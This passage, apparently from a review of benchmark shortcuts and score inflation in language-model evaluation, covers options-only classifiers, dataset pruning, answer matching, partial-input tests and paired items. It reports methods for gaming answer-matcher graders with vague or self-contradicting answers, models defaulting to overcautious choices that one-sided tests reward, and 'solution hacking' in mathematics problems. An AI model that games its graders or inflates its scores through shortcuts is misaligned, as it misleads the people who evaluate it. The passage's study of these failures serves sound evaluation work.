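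The benchmarks had between two and seven possible labels, so accuracies were not comparable. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

The word classifier had a kappa above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, which is equivalent to more than 60% accuracy when two labels are equally common. On SpaceNLI, which is about spatial relations, and Corporate Lobbying, a legal task, its kappa was above 0.6, equivalent to more than 80% accuracy. The scores of language models had a similar spread whether or not the word classifier did well, so these benchmarks were not simply easier.

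In the same study, Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that language models use these patterns. They compared the performance of 44 models on items the word classifier had labelled correctly with their performance on items it had got wrong. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifier had labelled correctly. After correction for the number of tests, the *p*-values for these four companies were between 0.059 and 0.089, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. For several other companies, the study had only two models and five benchmarks, too few to detect a small effect. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive, partly because items with predictable labels may just be easier.

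### Classifiers that get only the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a stronger classifier. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the right option without seeing the question. When a benchmark had no training data, they trained the model on half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

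| Benchmark | Correct from options alone | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 83% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 87% | 25% |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned HellaSwag) | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA (expansion of a science benchmark) | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |

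Earlier researchers found that a model prompted to choose from the answer options alone could get up to 70% of HellaSwag right, so they built GoldenSwag, a subset on which this works less well. But a trained classifier does even better on GoldenSwag than on the original, so the filtering left, or even strengthened, other differences between right and wrong options.

Using a language model to write wrong options seems to make the wording give away more answers. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU's four options to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, and the classifier's lead over guessing grew from 14 to 31 points. Some of the cues are easy to see. One question is about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. Nine of the options have the unit J/K, and the correct one is "0" with no unit, so looking for the missing unit is enough to find it. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters,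 calculated 2.88 J/K for the gas alone and chose the closest option, 3.2.

The 83% on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret than the 68.9% from the six features, because a language model can use factual knowledge to identify "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" as true without the question. Namjoo and colleagues argue that success on such pairs largely reflects knowledge of the world. If so, part of the 83% comes from the ability that TruthfulQA is meant to test. The effect measured with the six-feature classifier is smaller, but knowledge can't explain it.

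According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that reason step by step before answering sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then answer it. In one item, the correct option stood out from the others in content, and the models no longer succeeded once that was fixed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, the strongest of twelve models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from their four options, though memory may have helped with some of them.

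It therefore matters how a model got an item right without the question. Balepur and colleagues identified the items with a shortcut within the larger group that models could answer from the options alone. Given the complete items, models did much better on that larger group than on the rest of the benchmark, but slightly worse on the items with a shortcut. A high options-only score is a reason to inspect the items, but it doesn't measure how much shortcuts inflate the benchmark score.

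In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models only the options from six benchmarks, without any special training. Qwen2-72B got 48.8% of MMLU right. Its score fell to 35.3% when the researchers kept each right answer but replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. They infer that the models answered correctly mainly because they had memorised particular sets of options. But the replacement also removes any contrast between options that one person wrote together, so a model that used such contrasts would lose accuracy too.

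Their training experiment is better evidence. Training Llama 2 on questions from 15 MMLU subjects raised its options-only accuracy on those subjects from 30.8% to 63.1%, but on 15 other subjects only from 27.7% to 36.5%. Memorised items can evidently have a large effect. But memory is an unlikely explanation for the results of Chandak and colleagues, who tested their classifier on items that were not in its training data. Chandak and colleagues also got similar scores on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model. Memorisation and cues in the wording probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between benchmarks.

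### Deleting the pairs that leak most

One way to repair a benchmark is to rewrite its answers, but then someone has to check that each new answer is still true or false as labelled. Namjoo and colleagues developed a method that only deletes. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score for how strongly it supports the cues that the classifier uses. The score of pair *i* is

*b*ᵢ = Σ |β_f| × |Δ*z*_if| × *m*_if,

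where the sum is over the six features *f*. The weight β_f comes from the logistic regression. Δ*z*_if is the feature's value in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect one, in standard deviations. The factor *m*_if is 1 if this difference has the same sign as the average difference over all remaining pairs, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example with two features, the number of negations has a weight of 0.8 and the number of words has a weight of 0.1. Correct answers on average have more of both. In one pair, the correct answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations and 0.5 lower on words. The pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the word count adds nothing because it goes against the trend. In another pair, the incorrect answer has an extra negation and the correct one is one standard deviation longer, so the pair scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Audit-Prune deletes the higher-scoring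 pair first. The other pair is worth keeping because it makes negation a less reliable cue.

The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on the remaining pairs and compute its AUC with folds that keep each pair together.
2. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold, delete the pair with the highest score and return to step 1.
3. Once the AUC is at or below the threshold, go through the deleted pairs and restore any whose return keeps it there. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

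Retraining after every deletion is important because the classifier's weights change as the strongest cue weakens. When the researchers scored all pairs just once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With retraining and a threshold of 0.53, they kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the last step had restored. On this subset, TruthfulQA-476, the classifier has an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. Stricter thresholds leave fewer pairs, such as 401 at 0.51.

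The deletions are uneven across the 37 categories. At least one pair remains in each, but only one of 10 remains in politics, three of 16 in nutrition and six of 22 in superstitions, while all 11 questions that depend on the speaker's location remain. The subset therefore tests a somewhat different mix of knowledge. It ranks models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean the same order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so much of the change could come from having fewer items. The comparison covered 14 open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the order of the strongest current models could change more or less.

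Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers learn fewer cues from the cleaned data. They wrote 131 new pairs with the help of a language model and reversed the usual style, so that the false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length. They used TruthfulQA to train classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier got 26.7% of the reversed pairs right after training on all of TruthfulQA, about the same after training on a random subset of 476 pairs, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned subset. Training on the cleaned subset significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the reversed pairs, but did not significantly change any of them on 131 pairs in a natural style.

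This supports the claim that cleaning weakens the cues, but 45.0% is still below the 50% expected from blind guessing, so something in the cleaned data still misled that classifier. The experiment used TruthfulQA as training data, so it doesn't show how much the score would change for a model that is only tested on it.

Audit-Prune can't remove a cue that its features don't measure. It would miss a topic word that appears more often in correct answers, or a cue that works only in combination with the question. The researchers also used the same audit to choose the pairs and to report the final AUC, so 0.528 is likely to be a little optimistic. The method doesn't help with memorised answers either, since every remaining pair comes from the public benchmark. Another tester could use different features in place of the six, but Namjoo and colleagues warn that a large set might make the algorithm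 fit chance patterns in the data.

### Filtering with a stronger classifier

Adversarial filtering is an older method that needs no list of cues. It uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning and style. It then trains many simple classifiers to predict the labels from these embeddings, deletes the items they predict best, and repeats the training and deletion until the dataset reaches a chosen size.

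Namjoo and colleagues adapted AFLite, the best-known version of adversarial filtering, to TruthfulQA. In each round they trained 64 classifiers on random halves of the data and deleted the ten most predictable pairs. When AFLite had reduced the dataset to 476 pairs, the six-feature audit still had an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune and 0.715 after random deletion to the same size. AFLite and Audit-Prune preserved the ranking of models about equally well.

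The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it uses the features that Audit-Prune was designed to balance. AFLite may have removed cues that those features miss. But AFLite's embeddings also carry meaning, so it can delete a pair because the true answer is recognisably true. This is a serious drawback for a test of truthfulness, but it matters less for a benchmark whose answers can't be identified by meaning alone without the question. There, adversarial filtering has the advantage of finding cues that nobody thought to list.

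Cao and colleagues use the tested models to filter benchmark items. They shuffle an item's options four times and ask each model to choose an answer without the question. If a model picks the right answer at least twice, they delete the item as compromised. On the remaining HellaSwag items, the 17 models scored an average of 22.77 points lower than on the full benchmark.

Most of that drop can't count as score inflation without further evidence. A model that gets an item right without the question would probably get it right with the question too, so deleting such items lowers the score even if the model used no shortcut. Lucky guesses can also get items deleted. With four options, a model that guesses blindly has a 26% chance of being right at least twice in four attempts, and with 17 models, each item has many chances to be deleted this way. One Chinese benchmark had so few items left that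 the researchers did not report results for it.

### Letting models write the answer

If the options give the answer away, a benchmark can drop them. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model then receives the question, this answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than grading without a reference because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

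The researchers first tested answer matching, in which a model compares a written answer with the reference answer, on hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, where a program can check the written answers. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple choice reached 0.26, and most of its errors were cases where the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer by itself.

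Two of the researchers graded written answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent language models agreed with the two graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, the models being tested scored more than 20 points lower with written answers than with multiple choice, and the best reached 60%. Some models also changed rank. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

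Cues in the options explain only part of that fall. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest scores 70%, so guessing alone can account for ten points. Checking a proposed answer is also often easier than finding one, and checking is a real ability. Still, answer matching is the more relevant measure of how well a model answers questions without a list of options. In *From Small to Large*, the gap between smaller and larger models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the options were withheld, so multiple choice had made the smaller models look closer to the best than they were.

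Many questions don't work without answer choices. Some, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense, and others have several acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions for these reasons, and law, psychology and history lost more than the sciences. Like Audit-Prune, the method changes what the benchmark covers.

A matcher could also have weaknesses. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had models write answers that were needlessly long, vague enough to cover several possibilities, or correct at the start and contradictory later. With three of four matchers, these answers scored lower on average than plain ones. The fourth, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, gave inflated scores on GPQA Diamond and in some cases marked every answer correct.

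Marking answers as right or wrong was harder to manipulate than scoring them from 0 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, vague answers turned a wrong mark into a right one for at most 9.4% of questions, but raised the score on the 0-to-1 scale for up to 48.9%. The second figure counts even the smallest increase, so it exaggerates the difference. All the tricks came from fixed instructions, and a model optimized against the matcher might find more effective ones.

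Answer matching also works only when a question has one right answer or all its right answers are listed, so it doesn't suit translations or summaries, which can be good in many different ways. For these, Chandak and colleagues suggest LLM graders that follow a rubric, a set of written criteria for awarding marks.

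## Testing whether a model follows the cue and how much it gains

A partial-input test can show that a benchmark contains cues, but not whether a model given the full input uses them. A model that receives both sentences of an SNLI item could score high by using cues in the second sentence or by comparing the two sentences, as the task requires.

### What a leak leaves open

After researchers found the cues in SNLI, they often dismissed the results of models trained on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that such cues show only that a model could rely on them. They compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaway words. A person who sees only part of each example has to rely on those words, but the same person may still learn to do the task properly from the full examples.

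One test of whether a model follows cues used SNLI items that a simple classifier had already labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. The second sentence of each item was kept, and the first was rewritten so that the right label changed. In one item, the second sentence is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original first sentence has the girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which is a contradiction. The edited one has her sitting on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, so the second sentence now follows. Any cue in the second sentence still points to the old label, so a model that reads only that sentence will get the edited item wrong.

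The researchers wrote 50 such items for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, got 76–90% right for five of the changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 edited items from a related task, it got about 75% right. A model that ignored the first sentence could not have produced these results. But RoBERTa averaged 73% over the six SNLI changes, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. The cue may account for some of that difference, and the edited items may also be harder for other reasons. The "they don't" in the title is too strong for these figures, and the paper itself concludes that models overcome the cues "in many, but not all, cases".

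A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each input, scores no better than chance. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. The two code words together determine the label, but each occurs equally often with all three labels. A classifier that sees one sentence can therefore only guess, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

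They found a milder case in the real data. A BERT classifier labelled 70.1% of SNLI items correctly from the second sentence alone, 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the first sentence, and 88.3% from both full sentences. In one item that noun is "camera" and the second sentence is "The young boy is crying." The training data contains similar items in which a child smiles at a camera, so the combination predicts a contradiction. This may be a sensible guess about photographs, but the classifier can make it without the comparison of two sentences that the task calls for, and the ordinary partial-input test can't detect this.

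### Swapping half of the item

Srikanth and Rudinger edited their items by hand, which limits how many a tester can make. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the editing by pairing the second sentence of one item with the first sentence of a random other item. The two sentences are almost always unrelated, so the right label is neutral. Among the items that a model originally labelled entailment or contradiction, they count how often the swap changes its answer. A model that judges by the second sentence alone would never change its answer.

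The result depended mostly on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on RTE changed their answer after 97–100% of swaps, and models fine-tuned on MNLI after only 47–82%. MNLI has strong cues, and a model trained on its second sentences alone reached 62%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Strong cues did not always lead to heavy reliance, however. In reading comprehension, models trained on part of the input also scored far above the baseline, but the full models changed their answer after more than 95% of swaps.

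A model's accuracy and its reliance on the cue can also rise together. On MNLI, a version of GPT-3 changed its answer after 93% of swaps when the prompt contained no solved examples and after 62% when it contained nine, while its accuracy on ordinary items rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI items, since a memorised label would not help with a newly made pair.

A good result in this test doesn't rule out every shortcut. Two random sentences rarely share many words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences overlap would also change its answer after a swap. The method doesn't work for SNLI, whose sentences come from photo captions full of unnamed men, women and children. Annotators assume that both sentences refer to the same person. Only 70% of the 50 random SNLI pairs the researchers checked were neutral.

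### Moving the cue

Another approach is to move the cue while the right answer stays where it was. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this with logs of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. In the benchmark, a model must identify which step caused a run to fail. The benchmark's makers produced each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. As a side effect, the logs from 311 runs of a text game contain no written reasoning after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time in those runs. This cue is a feature of the log's format, but a tester could move a keyword in the same way.

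Without any training on these logs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs. Four small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found it in 99.7–100%. The researchers then had another model fill the blank steps with plausible reasoning, so that the reasoning ran to the end of the log, but left the error in place. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, while the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99. The added text could explain about 9 of those points, because a classifier with no access to where the reasoning stopped also lost about 9.

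The leak had a decisive effect on models trained on labels that correlated with it and was harmless for the rest. This difference isn't visible in the original scores, which would put the fine-tuned models 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard.

The result also depends on what the tester counts. When the cue moved to the last step, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved with it. Most of their wrong answers were other steps after the error. A tester who counted only the answers that moved with the cue would have concluded that these models hardly used it, even though their accuracy had collapsed.

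Two systems can get the same score by succeeding on different cases. On a second benchmark of agent failures, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that sees only the words of one turn at a time. Each found 82 of the 163 failures, but only 36 were found by both. The classifier found more of the errors that the benchmark's makers had inserted (66% against 48%), while GPT-4.1 found more of those that agents had made on their own (55% against 20%). They tied only because about two thirds of the errors in the test were inserted.

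### Adding a harmless phrase

A tester can also add a cue that has no bearing on the answer. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a set of tests for the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. For its negation test, they added a statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of the second sentence in 3,000 MNLI items. They chose the statement at random from six, all with a negative word. The labels stayed the same because adding a statement that is always true doesn't change the logical relation between the two sentences.

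GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% and that of Google's Gemini-Pro fell from 76.2% to 53.1%, while the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 stayed at about 54%. GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often than before, as one would expect if it associated negative words with that label. Its accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%, when the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

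Not all of GPT-4's 31-point loss comes from the negative words. In another test, the researchers inserted phrases like "red is red" five times in a row, and GPT-4 fell to 67.4%. Strange additions evidently confuse the model even when they contain no negation. The two tests also differ in the length and position of the added text, so subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of negation. Two of the six statements are also not plainly true. A careful reader might well doubt that "nothing comes from nothing" or that history never changes, and so hesitate to say that the extended sentence follows.

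Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. This can be checked against their results for three sizes of LLaMA 2 on items where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer." The percentages below show how often each model answered these items correctly. Guessing at random between "follows" and "doesn't follow" would give 50%.

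| What the second sentence reuses | Examples in the prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words | No | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Individual words | Yes | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| A sequence of words | No | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| A sequence of words | Yes | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| A complete clause | No | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| A complete clause | Yes | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |

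Accuracy fell steeply as the model got larger when the prompt included examples, but there was no such trend without them, and the largest model then did best on two of the three tests. In a published peer review of the paper, Lituiev (2025) calls the claim about size "not uniformly supported" and points out that the researchers never calculated a correlation between size and accuracy. Results for the later LLaMA 3 were also mixed, as going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered accuracy from 40% to 11% on reused clauses but raised it from 89% to 97% on reused words.

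The negation results are no clearer. With examples in the prompt, the smallest LLaMA 2 model lost 3 points, the middle one 9 and the largest 13. But the smallest had scored only 40.2% before negation, about 7 points above chance for three labels, so its score had little room to fall.

A near-zero score on misleading word-overlap items can mean that a model follows the cue or that it gives every item the same label, so it should be read alongside the model's score on ordinary items. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with examples, got 3.6% of the misleading items right and 100% of those where the second sentence does follow, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. It also got 57.8% of ordinary MNLI items right, which would be impossible if it gave that answer to everything, so the shared words probably did mislead it. ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, scored 0% and 100% on the same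 two groups but only 35.6% on ordinary items, so it may have been repeating one label.

### Safety filters that react to words

The same two kinds of error matter in safety filters, which are classifiers that screen text going into or out of a language model. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that current filters often rely on words that were associated with the label "harmful" or "harmless" in their training data, and that they perform significantly worse when the distribution of those words changes. A filter that had learned to block any request with the word "kill" would stop a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and it might let through a threat that avoids the word.

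Tasawong and colleagues also report that reducing this reliance is not enough to make a filter robust, and that training must also promote the features the filter should use. In the example, a filter that no longer reacts to "kill" would classify the question about the frozen program correctly but be no better at recognising the threat.

### Scoring both versions of a question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants their car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may correctly answer "drive" either because it uses the fact that the car must be there or because it defaults to "drive" on any such question. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash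 to buy a gift card can separate these explanations. The car can stay at home in this case, so only a model that defaults to "drive" will still give that answer.

These are paired items, two versions of a question that differ by one small edit which reverses the right answer. In one version an unstated requirement applies, and in the other the edit has removed it. Li and colleagues define two probabilities:

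- *p*_A is the probability that the model chooses the careful option (drive) when the requirement applies.
- *p*_R is the probability that it chooses the same option when the requirement is gone.

The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A model that always adapts its choice has a selectivity of 1. One that ignores the requirement has a selectivity of 0, even if it always answers "drive" and so gets every question of the first type right. Balanced accuracy puts this on the usual scale by averaging the accuracy on the two versions:

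balanced accuracy = [*p*_A + (1 − *p*_R)] / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

A benchmark that contains only questions where the requirement applies reports *p*_A. To see how far that differs from balanced accuracy, it helps to name the two errors. Over-activation (OA) is choosing the careful option when nothing requires it, so OA = *p*_R. Under-activation (UA) is missing a requirement that does apply, so UA = 1 − *p*_A. Then

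*p*_A − (1 + *p*_A − *p*_R) / 2 = [*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)] / 2 = (OA − UA) / 2.

The one-sided score is too high whenever a model is overcautious more often than it misses a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chose the careful option every time the requirement applied (*p*_A = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it didn't (*p*_R = 0.18). Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 1.82 / 2 = 0.91. Its one-sided score of 1.00 is therefore 0.09 too high, which is half of 0.18 because the model never missed a requirement.

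The formula for score inflation gives the same number. Suppose the model classifies 82% of the situations correctly and picks the careful option by default in the other 18%. That default is always right on a one-sided test and right half the time on a balanced test, so the inflation is 0.18 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.09.

### Ten models and a group of people

Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, with the help of a language model. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five of 22 trained annotators judged each version. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better option in each version and the edit changed which option was better. Two further checkers also had to agree that nothing else had changed. The researchers fixed the pairs before testing any model on them. Each model then chose between the two options seven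 times for each version.

| Model | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
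| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human annotators | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models score higher on the one-sided score than on balanced accuracy, by 4 to 11 points. Their ranking also changes, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on the one-sided score but fourth on balanced accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 moving up from fifth to second.

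Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the annotators, and its margin is well within the uncertainty of the estimate. The human figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers used the same judgments to decide which pairs to keep. A new group of people would probably disagree with the labels more often.

The two errors have different explanations. A model that answers "walk" when the car needs washing is following the salient cue, the short distance, which lowers its one-sided score. A model that answers "drive" when the user only needs a gift card is defaulting to the cautious option, which inflates that score. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 pairs, and there was no pair where it usually chose the other option in both. Llama 4 Scout usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 39 pairs and the other option in both versions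 of 19, so it had both problems.

Models missed the requirement most often in situations like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. In the 16 pairs of this type, they chose the careful option 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with 92–100% for other types of requirement. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. The models averaged 46% when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. They were overcautious about equally often in all types of situation.

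### How much the distance counts

For seven open models, the researchers could measure the pull of the cue more directly. They calculated

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for washing a car and, as a comparison, for getting coffee. A model for which the requirement settles the matter would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

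Every model's preference for walking weakened with distance, and it did so in much the same way for both errands, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Needing the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For six models, this shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they began to favour driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

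GPT-OSS-120B, the seventh model, correctly favoured driving to the car wash even at 10 metres. But it only weakly preferred walking to a coffee shop at that distance, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. Its right answer on the car wash is therefore poor evidence that it treats the requirement differently from the other models. The researchers measured these probabilities without letting the models write any reasoning first, so the curves may not describe how the models would answer after reasoning.

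### Remedies and graders need both versions too

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere can seem to fix the problem if the test is one-sided. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asks the model to list the conditions for reaching the stated goal before it answers. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by a statistically significant amount (0.04). For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions left *p*_A almost unchanged and raised *p*_R by 0.05, so the model became slightly less selective.

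A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's *p*_R by 0.31 and barely changed its *p*_A. Selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, but a one-sided test would have shown no harm.

Grading errors can also distort paired scores. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers. When its instructions described the requirement from the first version of each pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors. The grader's instructions should therefore match the version it is marking, though a simple program that reads the chosen option is safer.

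### A shortcut without a keyword

Sometimes the shortcut is in how a model solves a problem, and no edit to the wording would expose it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, using difficult problems from mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call it "solution hacking" when a solution reaches the correct answer but replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or an unsupported formula. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. It got the right answer but skipped the number theory that the researchers say the problem was meant to test.

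Their measure, derivation-adjusted accuracy, counts a solution only if its answer is correct and its method is sound:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the researchers' grading system classified 21.0% of those correct answers as hacks. Excluding them leaves 38.0% of the problems answered correctly (0.481 × 0.79). Across eleven models, the share of correct answers classified as hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy with hacks included, but Kimi-K3 (41.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.4%) scored higher with hacks excluded.

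The ten points between 48.1% and 38.0% are score inflation only if the benchmark is meant to show that a model can derive its answers. Someone who only needs the six primes would be right to search for them, and the search would work just as well on a new number. Ren and colleagues try to respect this distinction by accepting trial and error when it is a recognised method for the problem and covers all the possibilities, and by accepting numerical checks of results the model has already derived. But this makes the verdict depend on a judgment about what each problem was meant to test.

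They also told three strong models not to use such shortcuts and allowed them to give up if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The researchers infer that most of the lost score came from shortcuts. By their figures, 4.8 of the 8.2 percentage points lost came from answers classified as hacks and 3.4 from answers classified as sound, so the instructions also discouraged a good deal of sound work.

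All these figures depend on a grading system of limited accuracy, in which three language models vote and none votes on its own solutions. On 300 solutions that experts had also labelled, the system agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the solutions the experts considered hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of those they considered sound. Because it missed more hacks than it falsely reported, Ren and colleagues call their results lower bounds.

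That holds only where hacks are common. If a share *h* of solutions are hacks, the system would flag a share of 0.61*h* + 0.17(1 − *h*), which is less than *h* only when *h* is above about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses. The system flagged 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers. At those error rates, only about 9% would be hacks, and the model's derivation-adjusted accuracy would be about 44% rather than 38.0%. But the error rates must vary, because the system flagged just 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, which is below the 17% false-alarm rate. The 38.0% could therefore be too low or too high.

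## Graders that give marks for keywords

Ren and colleagues used language models to judge whether a solution was sound, because the final answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it. Teachers similarly have to judge whether a short written answer explains anything. An LLM can grade these answers in seconds, but if the question is about heat and particles, it may give the mark for the words "kinetic energy" even if the explanation is missing or wrong.

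### How an LLM grader marks an answer

An LLM grader works from a prompt. The one in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tells the model it is an expert grader, then gives it the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and the possible marks. In one example, the question asks what mitochondria do. According to the reference answer, they generate most of the cell's supply of ATP, a source of chemical energy. The student's answer is "the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". The model must reply with one of five labels (correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject) and a brief justification.

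That answer is hard to mark fairly because it is true, but many students know the phrase by heart and some of them couldn't explain it. A rubric lets a teacher settle such cases in advance. A holistic rubric describes overall levels, such as "beginning", "developing" and "proficient". An analytic rubric lists separate rules, and an answer that meets more of them gets a higher mark. The prompt can also include graded examples, which are other students' answers with the marks a person gave them.

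Suppose a question asks how heating water affects its molecules and its temperature. Here are three invented answers:

- Heating gives the water molecules more kinetic energy, so they move faster and the temperature rises.
- The water molecules have kinetic energy before and after heating.
- Heating takes kinetic energy away from the water molecules, so they slow down.

All three answers mention heating, water molecules and kinetic energy. The first explains what happens, the second describes no change, and the third gets the direction of the change wrong. If the grading rule only requires a mention of the molecules' kinetic energy, all three get the same credit. If it requires the answer to say that molecules move faster at higher temperature, only the first gets credit.

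A grader can apply the weaker rule even if nobody wrote it down. It may infer the rule from graded examples, much as the models tested by Tang and colleagues followed a trigger word in their prompts. Or it may read the reference answer, find a matching term in the student's answer, and fill in the rest of the explanation itself.

### What graded examples did to Mixtral's rules

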